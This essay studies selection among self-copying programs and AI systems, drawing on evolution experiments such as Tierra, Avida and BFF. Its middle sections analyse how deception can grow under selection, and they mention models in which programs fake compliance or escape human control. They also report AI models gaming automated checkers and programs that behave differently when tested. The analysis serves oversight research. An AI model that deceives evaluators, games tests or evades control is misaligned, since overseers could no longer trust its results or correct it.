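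No real population can do this. Alfaro and Carles note that earlier researchers added a cut-off to the equation to deal with its unrealistic growth at very high fitness, and that the population then advances at a constant speed instead of accelerating. Harris's results for unbounded fitness call for similar caution because they also rely on counting fractions of programs.

### Bacteria that keep improving

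The best-known evidence of fitness without a visible ceiling comes from a long-running experiment in which twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolve in a constant environment. Every day, researchers move 1% of each culture to fresh medium, where it grows for about 6.6 generations. They also freeze samples so that bacteria from different generations can later compete. Fitness here is the growth rate of the evolved bacteria divided by that of their competitor, which was originally the common ancestor.

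Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, followed fitness over 50,000 generations. It rose more and more slowly, as it would with or without a ceiling, so they compared two formulas for fitness w after t generations:

with a ceiling: w = 1 + 0.7007 × t/(t + 4431)

without a ceiling: w = (0.00515 × t + 1)^0.0950

The first curve, a hyperbola, levels off at a fitness of 1.70, while the second, a power law, never levels off. Both fitted well, but the power law fitted much better. It also predicted later fitness accurately from the first 20,000 generations alone, whereas the hyperbola predicted too little improvement.

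*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) then tested both curves on new data. The study ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations, leaving out three that the standard method could not measure reliably. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the hyperbola predicted a gain of 1.3% and the power law 3.9%. The actual gain was 5.1%, and all nine populations had improved. This is strong evidence against a ceiling at 1.70, though the power law's prediction was also somewhat too low.

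It is much weaker evidence that no ceiling exists. The hyperbola is only one of many curves that level off, and another with a higher ceiling might fit as well as the power law. The power law also rises so slowly that a distant ceiling would be hard to detect. It gives a fitness of 1.72 after 60,000 generations and 2.25 after a million. To reach 10, the bacteria would need about 6.5 trillion generations, or 2.7 billion years at the pace of the experiment. Lenski and colleagues conclude only that adaptation can continue indefinitely "or at least for a long time".

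It is also hard to infer the cause of the curve from its shape. Wiser and his co-authors derived a power law from competition between lines with different beneficial mutations and the tendency of such mutations to help less in bacteria that are already fit. But *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014), an analysis of the same experiment, found that a slowing rise in fitness does little to distinguish between competing explanations, including some in which mutations do not affect one another directly. Park and Krug mention that other researchers described the first 10,000 generations as a logarithmic rise, which also has no ceiling. Wiser (2015) also found the power law in digital organisms in Avida, in both the simplest and the most complex environments, so the pattern does not depend on the biology of bacteria.

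Even if bacterial fitness is unbounded, it rises far more slowly than fitness in Harris's example. At generation 50,000, the power law implies an improvement of about two parts in a million per generation. The bacteria have no locked lines, but Park and Krug give 0.25% as a typical share of *E. coli* offspring with any mutation, so nearly every offspring is an exact copy. These copies accumulate far faster than improvements arise, so most of the population can keep up with the rising mean.

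## What convergence of fitness implies about usefulness and deception

If a population concentrates near f*, the population's value to people depends on whether its programs reached that fitness by being useful or by deceiving whoever allocates the resources.

### Average usefulness

Harris treats a program's utility, its benefit to humans, as partly random. Programs with the same fitness can differ in utility, and people may be unable to tell how useful a program is even if they know its fitness and have read its code. The average utility of programs with fitness f is μ(f). Harris assumes that a population's utility is the average utility of its running programs, so its expected value is Σ xₙ μ(fₙ). For example, if 90% of programs have fitness 100, the rest have fitness 0, μ(100) = 10 and μ(0) = −5, the expected utility is 8.5.

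Harris proves that this expected utility converges to μ(f*) if the locking condition holds, f* is finite, and μ is continuous and bounded. Programs with fitness close to f* have an average utility close to μ(f*) because μ is continuous. The other programs may be much less useful, but their share of the population approaches zero and μ is bounded, so their effect on the average also approaches zero. For example, if μ always lies between −10 and 10, and 0.1% of programs are far from f*, those programs shift the average by at most 0.02.

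The limit μ(f*) need not be high. Suppose μ(f) = f × (2 − f) and f* is 2. Utility is highest, at 1, when fitness is 1, and falls to 0 when fitness is 2. By the theorem, selection would then take a population from useful programs to useless ones.

The theorem also concerns an expected value, and the actual outcome can be far from it. Suppose that 90% of the programs near f* have utility 10 and 10% have utility −10, so that μ(f*) is 8. If one locked line fills the machine, all the running programs are copies of the same program and presumably have the same utility. Their average utility is then either 10 or −10, and 8 is the average over possible histories.

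Research on Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, gives some idea of what to expect of μ at high fitness. If a program's score is its true value plus an error, the result of selecting only programs with very high scores depends on how common extreme errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, assuming that errors are unrelated to true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

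In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's cases, value and error both follow bell curves. If they are independent and value has twice the variance of error, about two thirds of a very high score comes from value, so selecting for the score still helps. In their other case, extreme errors are fairly common and less valuable programs tend to have larger errors. With one choice of numbers, the average value of all programs is 1, but the average value of those that score above 100 is about 0.0001. A finite f* limits how high selection can push the score, but it doesn't determine which of these cases applies.

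### When one program can do unlimited harm

Suppose a single badly misaligned program is enough to cause a catastrophe. Harris represents this with a utility of log f, which is 4.6 for a program with fitness 100 and minus infinity for a program with fitness 0. If even one program in a billion has fitness 0, the average utility is minus infinity, however useful the others are. Concentration makes the share of such programs approach zero, but the average remains minus infinity unless the share reaches zero.

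If the harm a program can do is limited, the theorem applies again, though when the limit is high, it can take a long time for bad programs to become rare enough to have little effect on average utility. For example, if each bad program has a utility of minus one billion, one bad program per million lowers the average by 1,000, while one per trillion lowers it by 0.001.

If a catastrophe needs to happen only once, the number of bad programs that ever run matters, not their eventual share of the population. In the earlier example that started with 10,000 unlocked programs, those with fitness 0 made up only 4% of the population by the fourth generation, but more than 22,000 of them had run by then. Locking prevents a lasting decline in average fitness but does little to prevent harm in the meantime.

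If reachable fitness is unbounded, average utility can stay low even when harm is limited. In the earlier example where fitness rises ten-thousandfold per generation, about 89% of programs are dead in every generation. If a dead program has utility −1 and no other program has utility above 1, average utility never rises above about −0.78, while mean fitness grows forever.

### Deception as part of fitness

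Harris then considers evaluators whom programs can deceive. Each program has a capability part and a deception part, and

fitness = contribution of capability + contribution of deception

A program's capability and its deception strategy are inherited independently. The probability that a program writes a successor with a given capability and a given deception strategy is the product of the two separate probabilities. A deceptive program is therefore as likely as an honest one to write a capable successor.

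If the locking condition holds and f* is finite, both contributions converge to their highest reachable values, for example 10 for capability and 4 for deception.

1. Because the parts vary independently, any capability that is reachable in some generation can occur together with any deception strategy that is reachable in that generation.
2. Locking keeps good values of each part available in later generations, so programs can eventually combine the best of both. Hence f* = 10 + 4 = 14.
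3. Mean fitness converges to 14 by the earlier theorem. The mean contribution of capability can't exceed 10 and that of deception can't exceed 4, so both must approach these values. If mean fitness is 13.9, for instance, the mean contribution of deception is at least 3.9.

Deception reaches its maximum in this model however little it contributes to fitness, but this may take a very long time. If capability contributes 10 and deception at most 0.01, a fully deceptive line grows only 0.1% faster per generation than an equally capable honest one. Starting from one program in a thousand, it needs about 6,900 generations to equal the honest line in number. The result is more worrying when evaluators are easy to fool, because deception then spreads quickly.

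### If deception costs capability

The independence assumption is doubtful. A program has limited memory and running time, and what it spends on managing an evaluator's impressions it cannot spend on the task. Let c and d be the contributions of capability and deception, neither of them negative, so that fitness is c + d. The outcome depends on which combinations are possible:

| Possible combinations | Fitness with capability only | Fitness with deception only | Fittest program |
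|---|---|---|---|
| c + 2d ≤ 3 | 3 | 1.5 | honest: c = 3, d = 0 |
| 2c + d ≤ 3 | 1.5 | 3 | wholly deceptive: c = 0, d = 3 |
| c² + d² ≤ 9 | 3 | 3 | mixed: c = d = 2.12, with fitness 4.24 |

In the first row, each unit of deception costs two units of capability, so selection produces honest programs even though evaluators reward deception as much as capability. In the second row, each unit of capability costs two units of deception, and selection produces programs with no capability. In all three cases, mean fitness converges to f* if the fittest program is reachable and the locking condition holds. But the contributions of capability and deception don't both reach their maxima, because no program can have both.

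Evaluators can influence the result by changing what they reward. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) analyzes what to reward when people, such as students and job applicants, can either improve themselves or game the assessment. In the second row of the table, honest programs become the fittest if deception counts for less than half as much as capability.

Biologists have studied a similar question about animal signals. An older theory, the handicap principle, held that signals must lower the sender's fitness to be honest. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) explains that later models contradicted this, and that the fitness a sender would lose by cheating maintains honesty. Similarly, in the first row, the honest program loses nothing by being honest, while a deceptive one would lose more than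 it gains.

Punishing deception can have the opposite effect if people make mistakes. In their model of humans and AI, Lo and Zhao compare four types of program:

- Self-directed programs put everything into their own reproduction.
- Compliant programs give up 10% of their offspring to help people.
- Display programs give up 15% to look compliant without helping.
- Escape programs give up 20% to reproduce outside human control.

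People cut the offspring of programs that they judge to be self-directed, but they misjudge 10% of the self-directed programs and 10% of the compliant ones. Display and escape programs always avoid the penalty. If the penalty is a 10% cut in offspring, self-directed programs grow fastest. At 30% compliant programs do, and at 90% display programs do. Compliant programs grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Above that range, display programs overtake them because some compliant programs are penalized by mistake.

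Better judgment solves this problem in the example. If people misjudged only 5% of programs, selection would favor compliance even with a penalty of 100%. But if faking compliance were easier than complying, selection would not favor compliance at any penalty.

### Faster search toward the wrong target

Programs can also end up with the wrong behavior without deceiving anyone, because the test is wrong. Lo and Zhao prove this in the model they used to compare the speeds of selection, learning and search. In that model, the best fraction of programs choosing behavior a equals the probability that a succeeds. For example, this probability might be 0.6, while an evaluator picks the variants closest to 0.7 and learning also moves programs toward 0.7.

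According to their theorem, programs aimed at the wrong target improve toward it exactly as fast as they would toward the right one, and generating more variants speeds up that improvement. But their growth regret (the logarithmic growth they lose), measured against the right target, approaches a fixed positive value. Selection on real outcomes can still correct the population as a whole, because a line that has behaved correctly from the start eventually outgrows the misdirected programs.

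If the misdirected programs begin at 0.4, they pass the right behavior, 0.6, on their way to the wrong one, 0.7. Their growth regret falls from 0.081 to almost nothing as they approach 0.6, then rises to 0.023 as they move on to 0.7, but the evaluator sees steady improvement the whole time. With one variant per generation, they pass 0.6 after about three generations. With more variants, they would reach and pass it sooner.

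Selection corrects the error much more slowly. If the evaluator's target is 0.7 and one program in 10,000 belongs to the correct line, that line needs about 400 generations to make up half of the population. If the target is 0.62, the line needs about 11,000 generations, because the misdirected programs lose very little growth. A small error in a test may therefore last longer than a large one.

The correction can work only if the correct line already exists, because the model has no mutation, and if reproduction depends on real outcomes. If people use the same faulty test to guide program design and to allocate computing resources, selection also pushes in the wrong direction.

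### Objective tests instead of human judgment

Harris tentatively suggests that reproduction should depend on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. If fooling people earns a program no resources, deception adds nothing to its fitness, and selection no longer favors it. But selection won't remove existing deception unless deception makes programs less capable.

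There are good reasons to distrust human judgment as a basis for selection. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) cites studies in which training AI systems on human feedback made them manipulative or more broadly dishonest. It also describes how rewarding a system for changing people's beliefs, without specifying how it may do so, encourages distortion and coercion.

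Harris concedes that objective tests would not eliminate reward hacking, in which a program raises its score without doing what the test is supposed to measure. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects examples of this from evolving programs. The same additive model applies to reward hacking. If fitness is capability plus skill at gaming the test, and the two are inherited independently, both rise to their maxima. Objective tests remove the selection for fooling people, but the programs may be no more useful than before.

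Experiments with automated scoring confirm that this can happen quickly. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), one automated checker could not detect unnecessary citations. The AI model trained against it added more of them, and the checker's final score was 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training on a fixed pass/fail test favors gamed answers over correct ones, even though the test rewards both equally.

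*Grounded Scaling* (2026) proves that if rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the test's probabilities for outcomes differ from the true ones by at most 1% in total, the measured average reward is within 0.02 of the true average. As in Harris's utility theorem, a small share of errors can do only limited harm if each error is limited. But this guarantee holds only if the error is still small after training, and training leads programs toward whatever the test gets wrong.

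*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) finds that tests are accurate, use few resources and are hard to game only where people can check proofs, run programs or apply the rules of a game. For other work, human raters, learned scoring models and AI judges all fail under enough optimization pressure.

A test can also be accurate but leave out something important. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) considers programs that must sometimes choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. If a test rewards only completed tasks, the line that always chooses the task grows fastest. But if that line moves to an environment that sometimes rewards only conduct, it dies out the first time that happens, like the earlier line that always chose the same behavior. Brennan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which models trained to exploit coding tests later behaved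 badly in unrelated safety tasks. This is a reason to doubt that the tendencies to game tests and to deceive people are inherited independently, and therefore to doubt that objective tests would keep deception out.

Checking a small sample of real results may be a better safeguard than relying on any one test. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small language model on arithmetic problems that came with a suggested answer, which was right only about 30% of the time. When a learned scoring model supplied all the rewards, the score rose to 0.959 while true accuracy fell from a peak of 0.818 to 0.318, because the model had learned to copy the suggestion almost every time. Checking 5% of the answers prevented this if the training method gave the checked results the correct weight. Without this weighting, replacing 5% of the scores with true results left accuracy at 0.320,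 and replacing 20% raised it only to 0.448. Arithmetic answers are easy to check, but for much of what people want from AI systems, the true result is hard to find out or appears only years later.

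## Experiments with programs that copy themselves

Researchers can run a population of self-copying programs hundreds of times from the same starting conditions. They have used such programs to test several predictions from the earlier sections, including survival of the flattest and the effects of frequency-dependent fitness.

### Tierra and its parasites

The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a virtual computer on which short programs compete for memory and processor time. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), Ray started each run with a single program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. The memory had room for 60,000 instructions. Once it was 80% full, with about 375 programs, a routine Ray named the reaper began deleting programs, usually the oldest or those that had made the most errors.

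A program's fitness was therefore the number of copies it could finish before the reaper reached it. Tierra gave the programs short turns on the processor. When turns were equally long, shorter programs had an advantage because they had less to copy, but Ray could cancel this advantage by making each turn proportional to the program's length. Variation came from random errors. About one bit flipped for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so between 3% and 8% of the ancestor's copies contained a copying error.

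When Ray favored small programs, they shrank. The smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's *Messenger*. In one contest, Ray switched mutation off and paired a program of 79 instructions with one of 89 that needed about 40% more steps than normal to copy itself. Fisher's theorem again predicted the winner, and the slower program died out before the system had executed a million instructions.

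Parasites appeared within the first few million instructions of a typical Tierra run, and a single flipped bit can produce one. The ancestor program uses patterns of four filler instructions as labels, with 1100 marking the start of its copying routine and 1110 marking the end of the program. If an error changes the first label into the second, the program finds its end label where the copying routine starts. It then measures its length as 45 instructions and copies only those, so its offspring has no copying routine. However, programs in Tierra can run each other's code, though they cannot overwrite it. When the offspring searches for the label 1100, it may find one in a neighbor and use that neighbor's routine to copy itself.

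This parasite has fitness 0 when alone, but it outcompetes its 80-instruction hosts when placed among them because it has little more than half as much to copy. As it spreads, hosts become scarce and many parasites can no longer find a copying routine within reach. Their failed searches count as errors, so the reaper deletes them sooner, and the hosts recover. The two populations rise and fall in cycles, like those of predators and prey.

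Ray observed these cycles with mutation switched off and every program producing only identical copies, yet the population did not converge. As in the prisoner's dilemma, fitness changed even though copying was exact, because a parasite's fitness depends on how many hosts are nearby.

With mutation switched on, an arms race followed. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites and dominated for long periods, until a parasite of 51 instructions evolved that could overcome their resistance. Ray tested 14 other variants of that length, and none could. Hyper-parasites then evolved. They could copy themselves, but they also took over the processor of any parasite that ran their code, so that the parasite copied the hyper-parasite from then on. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct. In the resulting uniform population, programs of 61 instructions evolved that could reproduce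 only next to their own kind, and cheaters of 27 instructions later exploited them.

According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Ray had expected to spend years tinkering before anything interesting happened, but complex ecologies developed the first time Tierra ran without crashing. Parasites had also appeared in the 1950s, in the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli's experiments with self-copying numbers. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) replicated those experiments in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*.

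Frequency dependence can also keep a population diverse. Ray started one run with self-copying programs of 20 different lengths and no mutation. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest lengths remained. When Ray added the 45-instruction parasite to the same community, 16 lengths, including the parasite's, remained after a similar time.

Tierra also provides some evidence about the error threshold. In long runs where length gave no advantage, programs of around 80 instructions eventually gave way to programs of 400 to 800. In two communities, the dominant length later moved to between 700 and 1,400, and both died out soon afterwards. Ray had not lowered the mutation rate as the programs grew. At the rates given above, a program of 1,400 instructions avoids copying errors in 25% to 57% of its copies, compared with at least 92% for the ancestor. Ray suggests that the genomes may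 have "melted". This fits the theory, with one difference. In the simplest model, a less fit program takes over beyond the threshold, but the last programs in Tierra left only sterile offspring. Two communities are too few for a proper test, but a third died abruptly when Ray raised the mutation rate.

### Slower copiers that win in Avida

Experimenters have more control over fitness in Avida, the platform for the mutation-rate contests described earlier, than in Tierra. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) explains that success in Tierra ultimately depends on copying speed, while programs in Avida can also reproduce faster by solving problems the experimenter has chosen.

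In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), Wilke, Wang, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to test survival of the flattest. They evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors in identical environments, except that one population had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the program that came to dominate at the lower rate copied itself much faster than the one that came to dominate at the higher rate. The researchers then let the two programs in each of these pairs compete at several mutation rates.

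The slower copier won in all 12 pairs once the mutation rate was high enough. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, a re-examination of the experiment, explains that adaptation to a high mutation rate had produced programs that were less fit but very robust.

Which program wins depends on the mutation rate, as it did for the narrow and broad fitness peaks earlier. Wilke and Adami (2003) point out that a population's average fitness can rise even while its individual programs copy themselves more slowly, because the average includes broken offspring and robust programs produce fewer of them.

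The contests show that the predicted reversal happens reliably when two programs differ a lot in speed. They do not show how often evolution produces such pairs, because the researchers chose the 12 pairs with a large difference. Sanjuán and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, found the same reversal between two populations of an RNA virus, where the more robust population beat the faster one only when chemicals that cause mutations were present. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* reports a newer sign of the effect in neural networks that copy themselves with many errors. Lethal mutations became rarer during the experiment, while neutral and slightly harmful ones became more common.

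### Complex functions and temporary losses of fitness

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), studied how hard it can be for a population to reach high fitness. They started each Avida population with 3,600 copies of a program that could only copy itself. Programs received extra processing time for performing any of nine logic functions on 32-digit binary numbers. The simplest functions doubled a program's processing time. The hardest, EQU, which compares two numbers digit by digit and outputs 1 wherever they agree, multiplied it by 32. Because the rewards multiplied together, a program that performed all nine functions received about 34 million times as much processing time as a program of the same length that performed none.

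The populations evolved for nearly 16,000 generations, measured by the ancestor's copying time. Whether they evolved EQU depended heavily on which other functions earned rewards:

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

EQU evolved at least once whichever one or two simpler functions went unrewarded, so no particular one was necessary. But when no simpler function was rewarded, EQU never evolved, even though these populations tested about 21 million programs each, compared with about 12 million for those in the first row.

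The third row shows a limit of the theorems. Suppose a program performs EQU, is otherwise as efficient as the ancestor, and copies itself exactly at least half the time. The growth factor of its line is then at least 16 times the ancestor's fitness, so in Harris's equations, which count fractions of programs, mean fitness must eventually reach that level. But in a population of 3,600, such a program has to arise first, and in 50 populations none did.

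The researchers also traced every mutation in one line that evolved EQU. Its first 111 steps included 45 that raised fitness, 48 that made no difference and 18 that lowered it. Most of the harmful mutations had small effects and may have spread along with useful ones. But the last step before EQU destroyed one of the simplest functions and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had this version of the code. The next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers undid the harmful mutation in the resulting program, EQU disappeared, so this route to EQU had required the harmful mutation. Judging by the rewards alone, the EQU mutation made the program eight times as fit as its parent and four times as fit as its grandparent, even though it also destroyed a function worth a factor of four.

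Temporary losses of fitness helped in a minority of the 23 lines that evolved EQU. Five had a harmful mutation immediately before EQU appeared, and in three of these EQU depended on that mutation. Longer periods of reduced fitness may also have mattered, but the researchers tested only whether EQU depended on the last mutation before it.

Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013), in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, compared ordinary Avida populations with populations in which they did not allow harmful mutations. The ordinary populations reached higher fitness because some harmful mutations let them cross fitness valleys that the other populations could not. Covert adds that nobody can predict which harmful mutations will be useful, and that evolution may stall for very long periods without these rare useful ones.

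One way to prevent a decline in fitness is to delete every successor that scores below its parent. This rule raises the preservation floor to f*, but it may also lower f*, because it rules out every program that can be reached only through a successor that scores below its parent. Reserving some offspring for exact copies leaves those programs reachable.

### Copiers that arise from random code

Tierra and Avida both start with a program that a person wrote. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) instead started with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, in a simple language called BFF. In every round, the computer joined the programs into random pairs, ran each pair as one longer program and then split it into two again. The programs were not scored, but they could overwrite themselves and their partners, so a program that copied its own code over its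 partner's could spread.

Copiers took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. The researchers detected a takeover by compressing all the programs together, since many similar programs compress much better than random ones. Mutation was not essential, since copiers also took over in about half of the runs with no mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings.

Once copiers are common, they spread quickly. A program that doubles in number every round grows from one copy to 131,072 in 17 rounds. But a single copier often dies out before it can spread, like a new mutant in Park and Krug's finite populations. When the researchers added one hand-written copier to a random population, copiers took over within 128 rounds in only 22% of runs. Half the time, the copier is second in its first pair, so its partner's code runs first and may destroy it.

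The researchers also tried other languages. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, copiers took over within 1,000 rounds in nearly all of 1,000 runs. On a two-dimensional grid, several slightly different copiers were still competing after 20,000 steps. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, copiers often took over when the researchers supplied the first one, but none arose from random code even after billions of executions. The shortest copier they managed to write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) proved with a counterexample that a system that can run any computation doesn't necessarily allow copiers.

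Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other. They had only observed takeovers, however, and a copier may appear many times before it takes over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, developed a test for individual copiers. It runs a program with random partners, lets the resulting copies run in turn, and checks whether most of the bytes stay the same. They then compared how many programs they had to test, on average, before finding the first copier:

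| Source of the programs | Programs tested before the first copier |
|---|---|
| Interacting pairs | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes with the frequencies that interacting programs write | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

(The value 64 helps because it is the distance between the start of a program and the start of its partner.)

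Interaction thus finds copiers about six times faster than uniform random guessing, but a better choice of bytes is faster still. A better choice also helps when the bytes change gradually. With one byte in 200 mutating at each step, the best choice led to a copier after about 1.9 million programs, compared with about 950 million for uniform bytes. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction is not an unusually powerful way to search. This seems right, though interaction produces a fairly good mix of bytes on its own, while the methods in the last two rows rely on a person's knowledge of the language.

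A program must interact with others to take over, since it cannot spread without affecting them. When the researchers also blocked interactions that combined too many separately copied pieces of code, copiers still appeared but no longer took over. Testing five million programs is equivalent to only about 38 rounds in a population of 131,072, yet most runs of the earlier study had no takeover after 16,000 rounds. The later study mainly used a variant of the language with a different copy instruction, which may explain much of this difference. Even so, a population can find a fit program without that program spreading.

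### Copying and problem-solving in 32 bytes

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) started with random code and rewarded programs for useful work. The experiment divided 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes among 32 separate grids and assigned each grid a polynomial, such as 2n or n² + n. Each round tested the selected programs on three inputs. Programs that gave the right answers almost always got to run together with another program, though slow solutions slightly reduced their chance, while programs that failed got to do so only 30% of the time.

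To reproduce, a program that answers correctly must still contain code that copies it over its partner, so its fitness depends on both abilities.

Copying and problem-solving both evolved within a million rounds, but they did not improve together at first. The earliest successful copiers were long chains of instructions, each copying two bytes, that filled all 32 bytes of the program and left no room for code to solve polynomials. As these copiers spread, they displaced programs that could solve polynomials, so the number solved fell. Fitness rose while usefulness fell, even though no program was gaming the test.

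Another kind of copier later took over. It used an instruction that copies a whole block of memory, so copying took only a few bytes and left the rest of the program free for calculation. The number of solved polynomials then recovered and kept growing.

The compact copier was also more robust. In one series of tests, its copying code took up only four of the 32 bytes, so seven out of eight random changes would miss it. The researchers mutated each kind of copier one, four or eight times, with 100 trials each, and the compact kind kept working most often. The compact copier took over even when they removed the polynomial tests, though more slowly. This agrees with the theory that frequent errors favor robust programs.

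When the researchers disabled the block-copy instruction and its close relatives, programs evolved a loop that copied one byte at a time. This loop consistently replaced the long chain when the tests were present, but without them it had still not fully replaced the chain after ten million rounds. Rewards for useful work can therefore change how programs reproduce as well as what else they do.

Programs evolved solutions to the harder polynomials, like EQU, by building on solutions to easier ones. When programs could run only with others from their own grid, they solved nothing beyond linear polynomials. When 5% of pairings were with programs drawn from any grid, solutions to easy problems spread to grids with harder ones and evolved further there. A single large population with only one polynomial to solve did much worse, even with the same total number of programs and partial credit for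 nearly right answers.

Having to evolve a way of copying also made programs less likely to solve problems. In 2,000 runs with this requirement, the programs solved quadratic polynomials about 50–60% of the time and cubic ones 3.8–7.0% of the time. In another 2,000 runs, the system made an exact copy of each program that got to reproduce, and the success rates were above 96% for quadratics and 21.0–30.8% for cubics. Programs in these runs could use all 32 bytes for calculation and were always copied correctly, so the comparison doesn't show how much each advantage contributed.

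Some programs also evolved to behave differently during a test. The system placed the test input, a number from 0 to 15, in a memory register that always contained 0 when programs ran in pairs. A few lineages skipped their copying code during tests, which saved steps and reduced the penalty for slow solutions. Others stopped early only when the register was not 0, and this became more common when the penalty was higher. These programs still gave correct answers, so this was not deception, but random mutation and selection were enough to produce 32-byte programs that distinguish a test from normal operation.

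### Blind variation in small programs

All of these experiments use tiny programs, and some of the languages make evolution unusually easy. Ray limited Tierra's language to 32 instructions because almost any change to ordinary machine code breaks the program. The runs also explore very few of the possible programs. There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ Avida programs that are 50 instructions long, and each population in the EQU experiments tested at most a few tens of millions of programs. The experiments therefore can't show the best reachable fitness, or whether a population would have come close to it given much more time.

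The variation is also blind. Programs overwrite and recombine code, but none analyzes its own code to plan an improvement. Ray's cycles of hosts and parasites occurred even without variation, so they could also occur among intelligently designed programs if those programs can exploit one another. But survival of the flattest depends on frequent damage to offspring, and a program might avoid most of that damage by testing its successors before running them.

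The need for stepping stones is probably the finding least certain to carry over to AI programs. The lines that evolved EQU took 51 to 721 steps, while Lenski and colleagues wrote a 19-instruction program for it by hand. Knierim and colleagues cut the search for a program that copies itself from 29 million programs to 94,000 just by choosing better bytes. An AI program with similar knowledge could make many changes at once and skip the unfit versions in between.

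## Experiments with evolutionary search and self-modifying agents

In evolutionary search, people usually want one good program and do not care about the rest of the population, so they can store the best program found so far. Harris's theorem, by contrast, requires locked copies to take over the machine. Storing the best program ensures that the search eventually succeeds, but that may take far too long, and the other programs need not improve at all.

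### Why a search has to keep its best program

Rudolph (1994), in *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms*, studied the standard genetic algorithm, whose candidates are strings of bits. In each generation, the algorithm recombines some strings, flips each bit with a small probability, and draws the next generation at random, with each string's chance proportional to its fitness. Rudolph proved that the probability of the population containing a best string does not approach 100% as the number of generations grows.

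The proof treats the whole population as the state of a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one.

1. Mutation can turn any population into any other in a single generation, because there is always some chance that exactly the right bits flip.
2. Selection has some chance of leaving the population as it is. Any population can therefore follow any other.
3. In a finite chain with this property, the probability of each state settles at a fixed value above zero, wherever the chain starts.
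4. Some populations contain no best string. Their probability also settles above zero, so the probability that a best string is present stays below 100%.

The algorithm repeatedly finds the best string and loses it. For example, suppose a population has two programs, each either good (fitness 10) or bad (fitness 1), and each program changes type with probability 1% per generation. Usually both are good, but about once in 3,000 generations the last good program disappears, and another takes about 50 generations on average to appear. In the long run, the population has no good program 1.7% of the time. Larger populations lose their best program much less often, but the chance is never zero.

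Rudolph then added one extra place to store the best string found so far. The algorithm updates this place whenever the population contains something better, but does not breed from it. Until a best possible string is stored, each generation has at least some minimum chance of producing one, and once stored, it stays there. The probability that the algorithm holds a best possible string therefore approaches 100%. Rudolph's *Convergence of Evolutionary Algorithms in General Search Spaces* extends the theory to candidates of any kind, in searches where the best candidate always survives selection.

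A stored program takes no places from the running programs, so Rudolph's algorithm never stops searching. In the example with two programs, the stored program stays good forever, but both running programs are still bad 1.7% of the time. A locked line, by contrast, competes for places until it fills the machine. This raises mean fitness to the maximum but can end the search on a finite machine.

### A guaranteed result that takes billions of years

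Rudolph noted that convergence in infinite time has little practical value, since checking every string in a finite set takes only finite time. The speed of the search matters in practice, and a misleading score can make it extremely slow.

*Frequency Fitness Assignment* (2020) gives an example called the Trap function. A string's fitness is the number of ones in it, except that the string of all zeros has the highest fitness. Every small improvement therefore leads away from the best string. Suppose a search keeps one string, makes a copy in which each of the s bits flips with probability 1/s, and keeps the better of the two. It soon reaches the string of all ones. After that, it can improve only by flipping every bit at once, which has probability (1/s)^s for each copy.

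With 20 bits, this takes about 10²⁶ attempts on average. A computer that tests a billion strings per second would need more than three billion years. The same computer could check all 1,048,576 strings in about a thousandth of a second.

Most misleading landscapes are probably less extreme. In the Jump function, which *Frequency Fitness Assignment* (2021) also discusses, the score leads toward the best string until only w bits are wrong, where a region of very bad scores blocks the way. For a string of s bits, the expected time to find the best string is of order s^w + s ln s. With 20 bits, s^w is 400 for a gap two bits wide, 8,000 for three bits and 3.2 million for five.

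Both papers study a selection rule that prefers candidates whose scores have rarely come up, whether those scores are good or bad. Under this rule, the Trap function is no harder to maximize than a count of ones. A search can thus benefit from trying some candidates that look unpromising. Recent experiments with self-modifying agents do this by keeping an archive.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its archive

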